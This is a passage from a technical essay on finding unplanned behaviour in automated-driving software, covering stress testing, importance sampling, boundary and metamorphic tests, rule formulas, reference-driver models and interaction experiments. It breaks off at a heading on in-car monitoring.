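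It may also favour absurd scenes, in which three unlikely things happen at once. Adaptive stress testing addresses this problem. Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, and Koren and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At every time step, a program chooses small disturbances, such as a change in a pedestrian's walking speed or an error in a sensor reading. Among the sequences that end in a collision, it looks for the one with the highest value of

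Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

where *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability of disturbance *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps. In practice the program learns by reinforcement learning or a similar method, with a large penalty for runs that end without a collision.

This method tends to rank several small deviations above one extreme event. For example, a crash at the van might happen if a cyclist swings out three standard deviations further than usual, or if he swings out 1.5 standard deviations further and the car measures his position with an error of 1.5 standard deviations. If both quantities are independent and normally distributed, the logarithms of the two paths' probability densities are −4.5 and −2.25, plus the same constant. The second path is therefore e^2.25, or about 9.5, times as likely. A team that tests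 one extreme at a time would miss the second path. The ranking is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities, and the single most likely path can be much less probable than thousands of other paths combined.

### Correcting for a deliberately dangerous simulation

Importance sampling estimates the total. The tester draws scenarios from a dangerous distribution *q* instead of the real distribution *p* and gives each failure a weight that undoes the exaggeration:

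estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of runs, *x*ᵢ is the scenario in run *i*, and *f* is 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a cyclist swerves in one of 10,000 real encounters, and the tester makes this happen in half of the simulated ones. Each run with a swerve then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 runs contain 50 crashes, all with a swerving cyclist, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one crash in 100,000 encounters. Random sampling would need about five million runs to produce 50 crashes.

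The formula's estimate is unbiased only if *q* gives some chance to every scenario in which the car can fail, because failures that are never sampled add nothing to it. Failures that are rarely sampled also make the estimate unreliable. In the example, runs without a swerving cyclist have a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would raise the estimate from 0.00001 to about 0.002. The tester would then know they had overlooked something important when choosing *q*, but the estimate would be nearly useless.

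The correction also needs the real frequencies. If cyclists actually swing out once in 1,000 encounters, the true rate is ten times the estimate. Li and colleagues mention another method, subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into more common steps. For instance, the car might come within 5 metres of the cyclist in one run in 100, come within 1 metre in one in 100 of those, and touch him in one in ten of those. Multiplying the three rates gives the same one in 100,000, but this method also needs the real frequencies.

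A tester can choose *q* by hand for a scene with one cyclist, but dense traffic has too many possibilities for this, because every vehicle can do something different at every moment. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., *Nature*, 2023) describes a solution. Feng and colleagues trained simulated background vehicles to decide when to carry out a dangerous manoeuvre and which one. Nearly all moments in traffic are harmless and contribute little to training, so they removed these and joined the critical moments together. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual vehicles and corrected the results by importance sampling. The evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic.

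The group managed to combine aggressive traffic with an estimate of the real crash rate, but that estimate applies to the human behaviour in its driving data. If drivers later learn to pull out in front of cautious robotaxis, the frequencies of driving manoeuvres change, and so does the correct weight of every crash.

### Testing the moment between waiting and going

Testers can also calculate where a car should have the most difficulty and test it there, instead of searching for dangerous situations. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to four open autopilots: Baidu's Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots that come with the simulators Carla and LGSVL. Each test places the car before a junction, a merge or a lane change, where it has to decide whether to wait or go. Another car, usually with priority, may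 be arriving, and a third car ahead limits the space the tested car can move into.

Going is safe in the worst case only if the car can reach the conflict point before the arriving car and still stop behind the one ahead. According to the group's data, the Apollo autopilot needs 5.0 seconds to cover 20 metres from a standstill and is then travelling at 8.4 m/s. An arriving car at 15 m/s would cover 75 metres in that time, so it must be at least that far away. Stopping from 8.4 m/s takes about 13 metres, so that much road must be free beyond the conflict point. These two distances mark the hardest case the car can still manage, and the group placed many of its tests around such cases.

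Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27%) revealed a defect:

| Situation | Tests | Any defect | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a main road | 4,687 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 21.5% | 6.8% |
| Crossing with a yield sign | 3,622 | 50.2% | 6.1% |
| Crossing with traffic lights | 230 | 34.8% | None |

Most defects at yield signs were violations without a collision, such as two cars in the crossing area at once or a car that stopped inside it. More than half of the lane-change defects were software failures in Apollo. Autoware had no lane-change defects, but only because it never changed lanes in its 381 tests.

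The percentages are not crash rates, because the group deliberately chose difficult cases and a finer grid of tests around a dangerous point would have raised the count. The pattern of problems is more informative than their total number. They mostly appeared where an autopilot switched from driving cautiously to making progress, and often in a very narrow range.

For example, LGSVL's autopilot started from a standstill at a yield sign. When the arriving car was 44.4 metres away, the autopilot let it pass. At 45.0 and 45.6 metres, the two cars collided. At 46.3 metres, the autopilot's car got across first, although both cars were in the crossing area at once. The collision range was therefore less than 2 metres wide. A random test with distances of up to 320 metres would fall in that range less than 1% of the time, so the group has good grounds for claiming that such failures are hard to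 find by random simulation.

Many of these failures look like functional insufficiencies, because the planner overestimates how quickly its own car can cross. Apollo showed something closer to emergence when it approached a merge at 15 m/s. It mostly went first when the other car was 65 to 80 metres from the merge, but waited when the other car was 90 to 150 metres away, which makes little sense because that car had further to travel. Beyond about 160 metres, Apollo went first again.

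This pattern arose because Apollo was also driving the other car. When the other car was further away, it had time to move sideways within its lane and pass first, but when it was close, it had no time for that, so it stopped and let the merging car in. Nobody got hurt in these runs, but an engineer could not have predicted the result from the merging car alone, and a test with an unresponsive second car would not have revealed it.

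The tests leave out some sources of trouble. Apollo and Autoware received the three-car scenes as data from the simulator, so the tests could not reveal errors in recognising a car. To make the results reproducible, Li and colleagues also fixed the random settings, switched off Apollo's option to run several tasks in parallel and forced Autoware's modules into a strict order. This was sensible for comparing cases, but it removed variations in timing between modules, which can cause unplanned behaviour. They accept that readers may consider commercial systems more trustworthy than these open ones, but argue that road experience also gives reason for doubt.

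### Passing the hard case and failing the easy one

In 2025 the group reported results for eight autopilots. The four it added, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, are end-to-end systems. Seven of the eight failed when changing from caution to progress in at least two of the four situations, and LMDrive did so in one. At yield signs, every system except LMDrive failed this way in 47.5 to 71.5% of the tests. LMDrive failed there more generally, sometimes by taking the wrong route.

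The new finding was that some autopilots lack what Li and colleagues call rationality: they can handle a situation but fail in an easier one. A rational autopilot that can merge ahead of a car 80 metres away can also do so when the car is 100 metres away and nothing else has changed. Developers rely on this when they test the hardest case and assume that easier ones will work. All four end-to-end systems violated rationality in one or two situations each, with safety failures in 1.7 to 7.3% of the tests. Apollo was the only modular system to violate it, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

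Small changes that should not matter also altered the outcome. LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a car 35 metres away. When the group added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both. In earlier tests, some autopilots passed a scene but failed it after testers rotated it on the map.

If failures occur among the easy cases as well as at the boundary between possible and impossible, testers cannot concentrate on the boundary alone. The group recommends building rational autopilots, and its 2024 paper argued for limiting AI to perception. Waymo and Tesla have taken the opposite approach, so their developers cannot assume that a car will be safe in an easy scene because it was safe in a hard one. Their cars do not necessarily share these defects, but nobody outside the companies has tested them in this way.

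Tests can also be so easy that a car passes them by luck. Suppose the car being tested never reacts. It approaches a merge at the same speed as another car, and they collide only if their distances from the merge differ by 10 metres or less. If a tester draws both distances at random between 0 and 200 metres, the tested car passes about 90% of the tests. Li and colleagues therefore want every test to force the car to change its speed.

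### Crashes that the simulated traffic causes

A search for collisions can succeed by making the surrounding traffic reckless. A simulated driver may ram the automated car from behind, and the crash then appears in the results as a failure. Li and colleagues collected figures on how often the simulated traffic causes the accident. In one manual analysis of AV-Fuzzer, a tool based on evolutionary search, it had caused 151 of 192 accidents. For another tool, DriveFuzz, it had caused 10 of 31. In a third test, with random starting positions and other cars that kept a constant speed, the other cars caused all 1,109 accidents.

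The group proposes making the other vehicles obey traffic rules and using only tests that the car could pass within its physical limits. Excluding impossible tests is sensible, since no planner can avoid a car that swerves into it from one metre away. But requiring others to obey the rules is too strict for finding dangerous interactions. A test suite in which everybody obeys them would have left out the fatal crash in Tempe, where the woman was crossing away from a crosswalk. Zhang and colleagues take the better position that an ADS should tolerate some misbehaviour by others, although they admit that the line is vague. The next section discusses how to decide which simulated crashes count against the car.

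Simulated drivers who are too polite or react too quickly also distort results. Suppose the automated car brakes needlessly at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s, with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver brakes equally hard, the cars collide only when that driver takes more than one second to react. A simulated driver with a reaction time of 0.8 seconds therefore always stops in time, while one with a reaction time of 1.2 seconds always hits the car, at about 25 km/h. The tester may run a million variations of the automated car's behaviour without noticing that the collision depends on the reaction time assumed for the other driver.

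Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021) wrote *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* for L3Pilot, an EU-funded project with 34 partners, including 13 car makers. The code consists of 155 main questions for developers. One sub-question on traffic simulation is whether the simulation addresses "emergent, cooperative and interoperability aspects". Other questions cover whether simulated road users behave like real ones, and whether the driver model includes how human drivers interact with automated vehicles.

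These are the right questions, and it is notable that an industry project asked about emergence. But the explanation printed with the question about emergence gives no method for addressing it. The code also prescribes no answers, so a developer may answer "no", though it recommends recording the reason if a question was not addressed. The code focuses on motorways and parking, where fewer kinds of road user interact than in a city, but Cao and colleagues expect much of it to apply elsewhere.

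### Simulators that learn from recordings

Some newer simulators are neural networks. They train on recorded drives and generate the camera images that would follow from the tested car's steering and braking. This suits end-to-end planners, which need images instead of a list of positions. Testers can also generate scenes that no camera has recorded. The British company Wayve presented such a model, GAIA-2, in 2025. In February 2026 Waymo introduced its World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates lidar data as well as images.

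These tools could make simulated sensor data much more varied, but it is less clear whether they make other people's behaviour more realistic. The recordings contain few near-crashes, so the network has few examples of what a driver does when a robotaxi cuts in at the last moment. If most recorded drivers had room to yield, the generated ones may yield too, even when a real driver could not. The network might also remove a pedestrian who walks behind the van, and the car would then pass a test that contained no danger.

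Results can also depend on the simulator. The planner that Gao and colleagues trained in closed loop failed about twice as often on two other simulators as on the one used for training. A developer with only the training simulator would have missed these higher failure rates.

Developers can check a simulator by rebuilding encounters whose outcomes they already know. Waymo could, for example, run its December 2023 software past the backwards-facing pickup in Phoenix. If the simulated cars avoided the trouble the real cars had, the simulator would be missing something that mattered on the road. Passing this check would still be little evidence that the simulator is accurate for scenes unlike any known one.

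### Many copies of one failure, and no complete list

A long list of failures can also consist mostly of near-duplicates. DoppelTest, a tool in which copies of the same autopilot drive all the cars, produced 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Li and colleagues report that only four of these accidents were distinct. The other 48 differed from these only in objects that were irrelevant to the car's decision.

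Evolutionary search tends to find the same failure repeatedly because it builds new runs from the most dangerous old ones. Once it finds a cyclist who causes a crash near a van, it will produce the same crash with a slightly faster cyclist and a slightly wetter road. Testers can reward runs for being different from earlier ones, or group the failures and fix one example from each group. With either method, they must judge which differences matter. For example, the van's colour probably doesn't matter unless the car fails to detect white vans.

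Even an exhaustive search can find only the failures that its parameters can produce. In the van scene, the search can vary the cyclist's speed a million times without testing what happens when a police officer waves the car past. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey et al., 2019) analyses this problem for systems that work in public surroundings. Developers can observe only a finite part of an open world, so they cannot show that a list of relevant conditions is complete, and the world keeps changing after they write it. The paper proposes repeated rounds of development and validation instead of one final proof.

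Developers can estimate how often a fleet will meet a type of critical situation that is missing from their list. Suppose the fleet records 10,000 critical situations, an engineer sorts them into types, and 300 types occur only once. The standard Good-Turing estimate is that about 300/10,000, or 3%, of the next situations will belong to an unrecorded type. The estimate assumes that traffic stays the same and depends on how finely the engineer divides the types. It does not measure how dangerous the missing types are.

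## Recognising unplanned behaviour in test results

A search in simulation produces far more runs than anyone can watch, so software has to select the ones worth reviewing. A test oracle is the rule or procedure used to decide whether a result is acceptable. Collisions are easy to detect because the simulator tracks every vehicle's position. Unplanned behaviour that happens to end safely is harder to detect because there is no collision to flag.

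A collision check flags needless braking by an automated car only if the driver behind reacts too slowly and hits the car. If that driver reacts in time, or the road behind is empty, the car passes the check even though it braked in exactly the same way.

In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise scenario tests for concentrating on collision avoidance. A car can pass such tests by being too cautious. Li and colleagues found that the Apollo autopilot waited needlessly in 12.7% of its merging tests, and a list of collisions would not include those runs.

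For emergency braking, testers can pair each dangerous scene with a matching harmless one. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) uses 356 such pairs. A system passes a pair only if it avoids the collision in the dangerous scene and raises no false alarm in the harmless one, so a car that brakes for everything would fail. But the tester has to know beforehand that the harmless scene requires no braking.

In practice, companies mostly test against their own requirements. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testing experts at nine companies in six countries. The experts said they plan tests from the function and its requirements, and judge the results by measures such as collisions, success rates, interventions and comfort. The sample is small, and seven of the nine came from the researchers' own contacts, but the account is plausible. A safety driver's intervention may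 expose some strange behaviour, but otherwise these tests will not detect a response that no requirement mentions.

### Rules written as formulas

Signal temporal logic turns a rule into a formula that a computer can check at every moment of a run. *FixDrive* (2025) gives this simple example, with speed in km/h:

□(speed < 60)

The box means "always". The formula also has a robustness value, which can be more informative than a yes or no. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) explains that the sign of this value shows whether the rule held and its size shows the margin. For this formula, the robustness value is the smallest value of 60 − speed during the run. If the car travels at 52, 57, 63 and 58 km/h at four successive moments, the margins are 8, 3, −3 and 2, so the robustness value is −3, which means the car exceeded the limit by 3 km/h at the worst moment.

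A tester could write a similar rule against needless braking, for instance that the car must never brake harder than 4 m/s² unless an obstacle is within 40 metres:

□(braking ≤ 4 or distance ≤ 40)

When a formula joins two conditions with "or", its robustness value is the larger of the two margins. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² with the nearest obstacle 45 metres away, the margins are −4 and −5, so the value is −4. If the obstacle is 500 metres away, the margins are −4 and −460, and the value is still −4. The formula catches both cases, but the value doesn't show that the second is much stranger. The 2024 paper describes a related problem with a formula for unsafe following distance, whose robustness value did not properly track the gap between the vehicles. It proposes a rewritten version of the formula.

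Traffic law is harder to formalise because legislators wrote it for people. German law requires a distance to the vehicle ahead that is "generally" "large enough" to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. According to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), legal experts first had to define these terms. *SanDRA* (2025) calculates the required distance partly from the automated car's reaction time. If both cars travel at 15 m/s and can brake equally hard, the safe distance is 15 metres for a reaction time of one second and 7.5 metres for half a second. Whether a car following at 10 metres passes therefore depends on the reaction time chosen.

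Rule checks find behaviour that collision checks miss. *LawBreaker* (2022) translated Chinese traffic laws into formulas and searched for scenes in which Apollo broke them. It found violations of 14 laws. Some, such as turn-signal violations, never led to an accident in the tests.

Such checks can also mark sensible driving as wrong. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that yes-or-no rules don't allow for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. Crossing a solid line to pass the broken-down van is a similar case.

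A test that checks only for safety violations will pass odd behaviour that breaks no rule. When Li and colleagues had Apollo approach a traffic light at 5 m/s, it always waited, even when the car ahead was far enough beyond the junction for Apollo to cross safely. Waiting broke no safety rule, and they noticed it only because they had separately calculated when Apollo could cross safely.

### A careful driver for comparison

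Testers can also simulate an attentive human driver in the same scene and compare the results. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, provides two driver models for determining which collisions a competent and careful driver could have prevented. In the first, the driver notices a car cutting in once it is more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 1.15 seconds to react and brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. In the second, the driver brakes in proportion to the danger and can start gently.

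The two models give quite different results. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, applied them to 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. They removed the human driver's evasive braking from the recording and let each model respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the humans had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second braked much earlier than the humans. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the sample includes only cases where the driver avoided a crash. Still, an automated car that looks safe compared with the first model could look careless compared with the second.

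The result also depends on how the tester describes the scene in numbers, as *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) showed for the regulation's three types of scenario. Waymo sets the strictness of its test by choosing the model driver's response time, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). In Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica collision, the model driver hit the girl at about 14 mph, but a driver who responded just a tenth of a second sooner would have hit her at about 12 mph, assuming braking at 8 m/s². According to a page about GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, UN guidance doesn't presume that any single approach is better, but expects manufacturers to explain theirs.

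Comparison with a reference driver is useful for detecting late reactions to other people's mistakes. It is less useful when the automated car creates the danger, because the reference driver would never have got into that situation. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) therefore applies a careful driver model to the other car. The researchers used the second UN model to assess how difficult each assisted lane change in live traffic was for the vehicle in the target lane. They caution that real drivers may brake differently, since people tolerate smaller gaps for a while after a lane change.

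Testers could apply the same idea to needless braking by imagining a careful driver behind the car in every run. The braking would then count against the car even on an empty road.

### Changes that should not matter

A metamorphic test runs a scene twice, the second time with a change that should not affect the system's response, and checks whether the response stays the same. The tester doesn't need to know the right response. Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they added a car behind the arriving one. Rotating a scene on the map was another.

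Li and colleagues also started new tests from the middle of earlier runs. If a car brakes safely from 30 m/s, it should brake just as well when a new test starts at the point where it had slowed to 27.5 m/s, and at that speed. Seven of the eight autopilots were inconsistent in this way. Apollo needed 26 metres more to brake from 27.5 m/s when it started at that speed than when it had slowed down from 30 m/s, and Autoware needed 22 metres more. In another test, the Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely from a starting speed of 5 m/s. When the group restarted it from the middle of that run, it accelerated less and hit the approaching car.

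Testers can edit the images given to camera-based planners. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six planners on 246 real scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. Each planner received three versions of each scene: the original, one without the pedestrian, and one darkened to resemble night. For all six planners, darkening the image shifted the planned path further, on average, than removing the pedestrian did.

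The assumption that darkness should make no difference is debatable. Human drivers often slow down at night, and an independent detector missed the pedestrian in about a tenth of the darkened images, so some of the movement may have been reasonable.

The weak response to the pedestrian is harder to excuse. The car was stationary in most of the recordings, so Yang and colleagues also set its speed to 4 and 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian in view came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Showing the pedestrian produced a clear avoiding response in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

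In this comparison, unlike in the metamorphic test, the change should alter the response. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into the path that the recorded vehicle went on to drive, and left all pixels except the object and its shadow unchanged. It tested six models at 5 to 40 km/h. For four of the models, seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by at most 5.6 percentage points. The two Alpamayo models did better, but even in their best case, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of the plans were unsafe.

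Both studies evaluated single plans, so the car could not correct itself a moment later. The failures are still serious when a collision is only two seconds away.

Manalu and colleagues apply the method to models that produce an explanation along with a path. They remove the object cited as the reason for the path and run the model again. If the explanation changes but the path stays the same, the object probably didn't cause the path.

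Metamorphic tests miss any response that is wrong in both versions. For example, a car that ignores the broken-down van will pass a test that changes the van's colour from white to red.

### Comparing two versions of the software

Developers can run the old and new software on the same scenes and examine every difference. This is the most direct way to find side effects of an update, such as rolling stops after a change meant to make cars more assertive. LawBreaker's tests included two versions of Apollo, and the newer one broke more traffic laws and caused more accidents. The comparison can also provide evidence in favour of a change. Theodoridis and colleagues trained one of their models, ReCogDrive, on edited scenes until it braked much better for hazards, and found that its ordinary driving was hardly worse.

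Comparing an old and a new software version cannot reveal behaviour that both share. It also shows differences that the update did not cause when the same software responds differently to identical scenes. Some planners generate paths partly at random, and modules that run in parallel can finish in a different order each time. Testers should therefore first run the old version repeatedly on the same scenes to measure how much its behaviour normally varies.

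Testers then need enough runs to detect a change in behaviour. Suppose the old version rolls through a stop sign in 1% of runs and the new one in 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 770 runs of each version. Fixing the random numbers, as Yang and colleagues did for one planner, makes individual pairs of runs easier to compare, but testers then miss strange responses that occur only with other random numbers.

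### Looking for new manoeuvres

Clustering can find unusual runs without a rule to check them against or an earlier version of the system to compare them with. Software describes each run by measurements such as speed, braking and position in the lane over time, groups similar runs, and flags those that are far from every group. In principle, this makes clustering particularly suitable for finding behaviour nobody has thought of.

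An unusual test result is not necessarily dangerous. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) cites a definition under which the arrival of e-scooters in a city would count as novel. The tester also has to separate unusual scenes, such as an escaped horse on the road, from unusual responses, such as a swerve on an empty road. If the measurements mainly describe the surroundings, the software will flag the horse even when the car slows down smoothly for it, and may miss the swerve.

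The way a program classifies manoeuvres can also hide the behaviour that testers want to find. Reichenbächer, Rasch and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation of Highly Automated Driving*, converted recorded drives into sequences of activities, such as lane keeping and lane changes, to find predefined scenarios. Testers could use the same sequences to list manoeuvres that appear in no earlier test. The method classes a lane change as invalid if the vehicle only slightly crosses the line and returns, which is sensible when looking for cars that cut in. But a car may make exactly this movement if one function keeps starting to pass a van and another keeps cancelling the move, and a tester who discards invalid lane changes will miss it.

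### People and language models as judges

Someone still has to decide whether a flagged response was acceptable. People can consider the whole scene, but they disagree. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025), three people with a background in automotive engineering judged 204 activations of an emergency brake. All three gave the same answer on a five-point scale in 73% of cases. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.70, below the 0.80 that researchers generally want for strong agreement. The judges saw only a view from above, and they might have agreed more if they had seen video from the driver's position.

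A language model could read the log or watch the video of every run and explain what looks wrong. This would be much cheaper than employing engineers, but good figures on how well such models agree with people about driving behaviour are hard to find. In CausalDriveBench, even the best model was often wrong about which objects affected the car, and a model that doesn't recognise why a car braked can't reliably judge whether it should have braked.

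Developers who want to use a language model to judge test runs should first compare its judgements with those of several people on the same runs. If they compare it with only one engineer, they can't tell a bad judgement from an ordinary disagreement. They should also check whether the judge and the planner are built on the same vision-language model, because both might then miss the same pedestrian.

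### Checking a prediction against what followed

An emergency brake acts on a prediction, for example that a cyclist will be in the car's path in 1.2 seconds. Betschinske and Peters, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, treat an intervention as correct if what happened next shows that the prediction was correct. They call this the Prediction Divergence Principle.

The difficulty is that a driver who sees the danger will brake too, so a collision that was about to happen never appears in the recording. The researchers therefore reconstruct what would have happened without braking:

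1. A simplified emergency brake runs on recorded traffic. It predicts everyone's movement for the next five seconds and registers an event when it has predicted a collision for more than 0.3 seconds and the time to collision falls below 1.6 seconds.
2. The program moves the car along the path it really took, but with the acceleration it had at the moment of the prediction. This represents a driver who has not noticed the danger.
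3. The other road user moves exactly as recorded.
4. If the two overlap, the prediction was true. Otherwise, the program counts the braking as a false alarm.

Drones recorded about 58,600 km of driving by cars on German highways, roundabouts, intersections and a campus. The system produced 358 braking events. The researchers excluded 108 because one of the tracks ended too early, and 46 because of possible errors in the data. Of the remaining 204, the method classified 36 as true and 168 as false.

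The false-alarm share of 82% is weak evidence about production cars, because the researchers built a simple emergency brake and did not try to make it perform well. The program's verdict differed from the three human judges' ratings by 0.31 points on average, less than the judges' ratings differed from each other (0.35 to 0.44 points).

The disagreements mostly involved close cases. For 21 of the 36 events that the program classified as true, at least one judge was neutral or disagreed. In 18 of these, a change in acceleration of well under 1 m/s² would have prevented the collision, so emergency braking was arguably excessive. For 15 of the 168 events classified as false alarms, at least one judge did not clearly agree. In each of these, the car had closely passed a cyclist, pedestrian or other road user. Many people would want a car to brake then, even if nobody would have been hit. Betschinske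 and Peters recommend using the method to help human judges but advise against replacing them with it.

The method is useful for detecting unplanned behaviour because it can expose a needless response that ended well, without requiring a rule for that particular scene. But it examines only moments when the system intervened, so it cannot find cases where the car should have braked but didn't. It also misses bad responses to correct predictions, and a pure end-to-end network may produce no explicit prediction to check.

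### Showing that two causes are both needed

These checks can flag a surprising response, but they don't show whether it is emergent. To find that out, testers have to determine whether the behaviour needs an interaction, which is the third question of the three-question test.

In a modular system, testers can look for the module responsible by replaying the scene and replacing one module at a time with a perfect one. For perception, the simulator supplies the true position and type of every road user. Any other replacement should do its job as well as its inputs allow, but it must not receive better information than the original module did. If perception misplaced a van, for example, a planner given the van's true position would avoid it, and the original planner would wrongly seem responsible.

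If perception mistakes the van for a road sign, perfect perception would prevent the crash, but a perfect planner would not, because it would still receive the label "sign". The cause is therefore an insufficiency in perception alone. In a different case, as in Tempe, perception keeps changing a pedestrian's label and prediction erases her history each time. The crash might be prevented by stable labels or by a prediction module that keeps the history. If either fix alone would be enough, both weaknesses were necessary for the crash.

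A perfect module usually responds instantly, so substituting one removes the original's delay as well as its errors. If three modules each wait a third of a second, replacing any one of them also gives the car more time to brake. Testers should add the original delay to the replacement and vary it separately. They should also start the replay well before the failure or restore the software's internal memory, because most of the autopilots in Li and colleagues' restart test braked differently when they started midway.

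Often a failure happens only in some runs, and testers then have to compare rates. In the simplest design, they run all four combinations of two conditions. With invented failure rates for the Tempe example, the results might be:

| | Prediction keeps the history | Prediction erases the history |
|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly stable | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Labels change often | 0.3% | 4.0% |

Erasing the history alone adds 0.1 percentage points, and unstable labels alone add 0.2. If the two effects simply added up, the failure rate with both would be 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4%. It is 4.0%, so the interaction accounts for the other 3.6 percentage points:

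4.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 3.6

The observed failure rate is far higher than expected even if the two risks multiply, as risks often do. Erasing the history doubles the failure rate and unstable labels triple it, so together they might give six times 0.1%, or 0.6%. If the observed rate had been 0.6%, the conclusion would have depended on how the tester assumed the risks combine, and a claim of emergence would have been weak.

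With 500 runs of each combination, the 95% interval for the interaction would run from about 1.8 to 5.4 percentage points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Searching for unknown interactions between conditions takes more care, because ten conditions form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level about two of them would appear to interact by chance alone. Testers should repeat any promising result with new runs.

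A two-by-two test can also show a strong interaction between low sun and a white van, but that would not count as emergence, because both factors only expose the limits of one camera. An end-to-end network has no modules to replace, so testers can only change its inputs, the surrounding software or other road users.

### Why replay can mislead

A replay can show crashes that would not happen on the road, because the other road users in it cannot react. Suppose an automated car braked one second late for a van, and the driver behind braked when the car's brake lights came on. If testers replay the scene without the delay, the automated car brakes a second earlier, but the recorded driver still brakes at the original moment and runs into it. A real driver would have seen the brake lights earlier and might have avoided the crash.

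The error can also make a car look safer than it is. For example, in the original drive, another driver may have let the automated car merge because it had begun to edge forward. A new version that stays further back and then pulls out suddenly will find the same gap in the replay, although a real driver might not have made room for it.

How much this matters depends on the test. In Olleja and colleagues' simulations, the other car always completed its recorded path, which is a fair approximation when the car behind it only brakes. Betschinske and Peters also assume that others are unaffected, but for no more than five seconds and mostly for road users in front. The assumption becomes less realistic the longer the replay continues after the car leaves its recorded path, and it fails completely when the suspected interaction is with another driver.

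Closed-loop simulation with reactive drivers avoids these errors but introduces others. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted a published driver model to each of 3,279 human lane changes and then placed the model in the same situation. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. Testers therefore can't assume that a reactive driver model behaves realistically, although the study tested only one model and newer ones may do better.

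Testers can guard against errors in the driver model by repeating the two-by-two test with several different models. If a model adds the same number of crashes to all four combinations, the error cancels out when the tester calculates the interaction. It doesn't cancel if the model fails mainly when the automated car brakes late, because late braking may be what the two conditions produce together. An interaction that persists under quite different driver models is much more credible.

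### What a record of intended behaviour must contain

Even a well-designed experiment cannot show that a behaviour was unplanned. That requires a record of what the developers intended, written before the test. For the broken-down van, an entry could look like this:

| The record states | Example |
|---|---|
| The scene and its limits | Stationary vehicle in the lane, dry or wet road, speeds up to 50 km/h |
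| The intended response, as a range | Brake at no more than 5 m/s², stop 2 to 6 metres behind the vehicle, pass when the view is clear |
| What takes priority in a conflict | Do not enter the oncoming lane without a clear view, even if traffic builds up behind |
| Side effects the developers accept | The car may block the lane for up to two minutes |
| What the response relies on | Remote staff answer a request within 20 seconds |
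| Who approved it, when, and for which software version | Name, date and version number |

Testers can check a result against the ranges of expected behaviour in the record. Almost any behaviour could fit a requirement only that the car respond safely and appropriately, while a single prescribed path would make every harmless variation look like a deviation.

The priorities and accepted side effects matter most for interactions. In the San Antonio flood, a record could have shown whether Waymo wanted its car to slow down and continue through water of uncertain depth, and whether avoiding a stop on a fast road took priority. The assumptions matter for fleets. Before the San Francisco power cut, an entry stating that the cars relied on quick answers from remote staff could have prompted someone to ask how many cars might need an answer at once.

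An end-to-end network has no written rules from which developers could later work out what they had intended, so they need to record the intended behaviour before they see how the network drives. Otherwise they may describe what it does and call that intended. If they later decide to keep a surprising behaviour, they need to add it to the record as a new entry with its own date and reason, and the earlier runs still count as unplanned behaviour.

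## Monitoring vehicles on the road

After release, an automated car will sooner or later encounter a scene that nobody tested and that no record of intended behaviour covers. Developers can look for the resulting problems in the car itself and across the fleet. In the car, software called a runtime monitor checks the driving system as it operates and raises an alarm when a condition is met, ideally while there is still time to brake. Fleet monitoring combines data from thousands of cars, usually hours or days later, and can reveal patterns that no single drive shows.

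### Alarms inside the car

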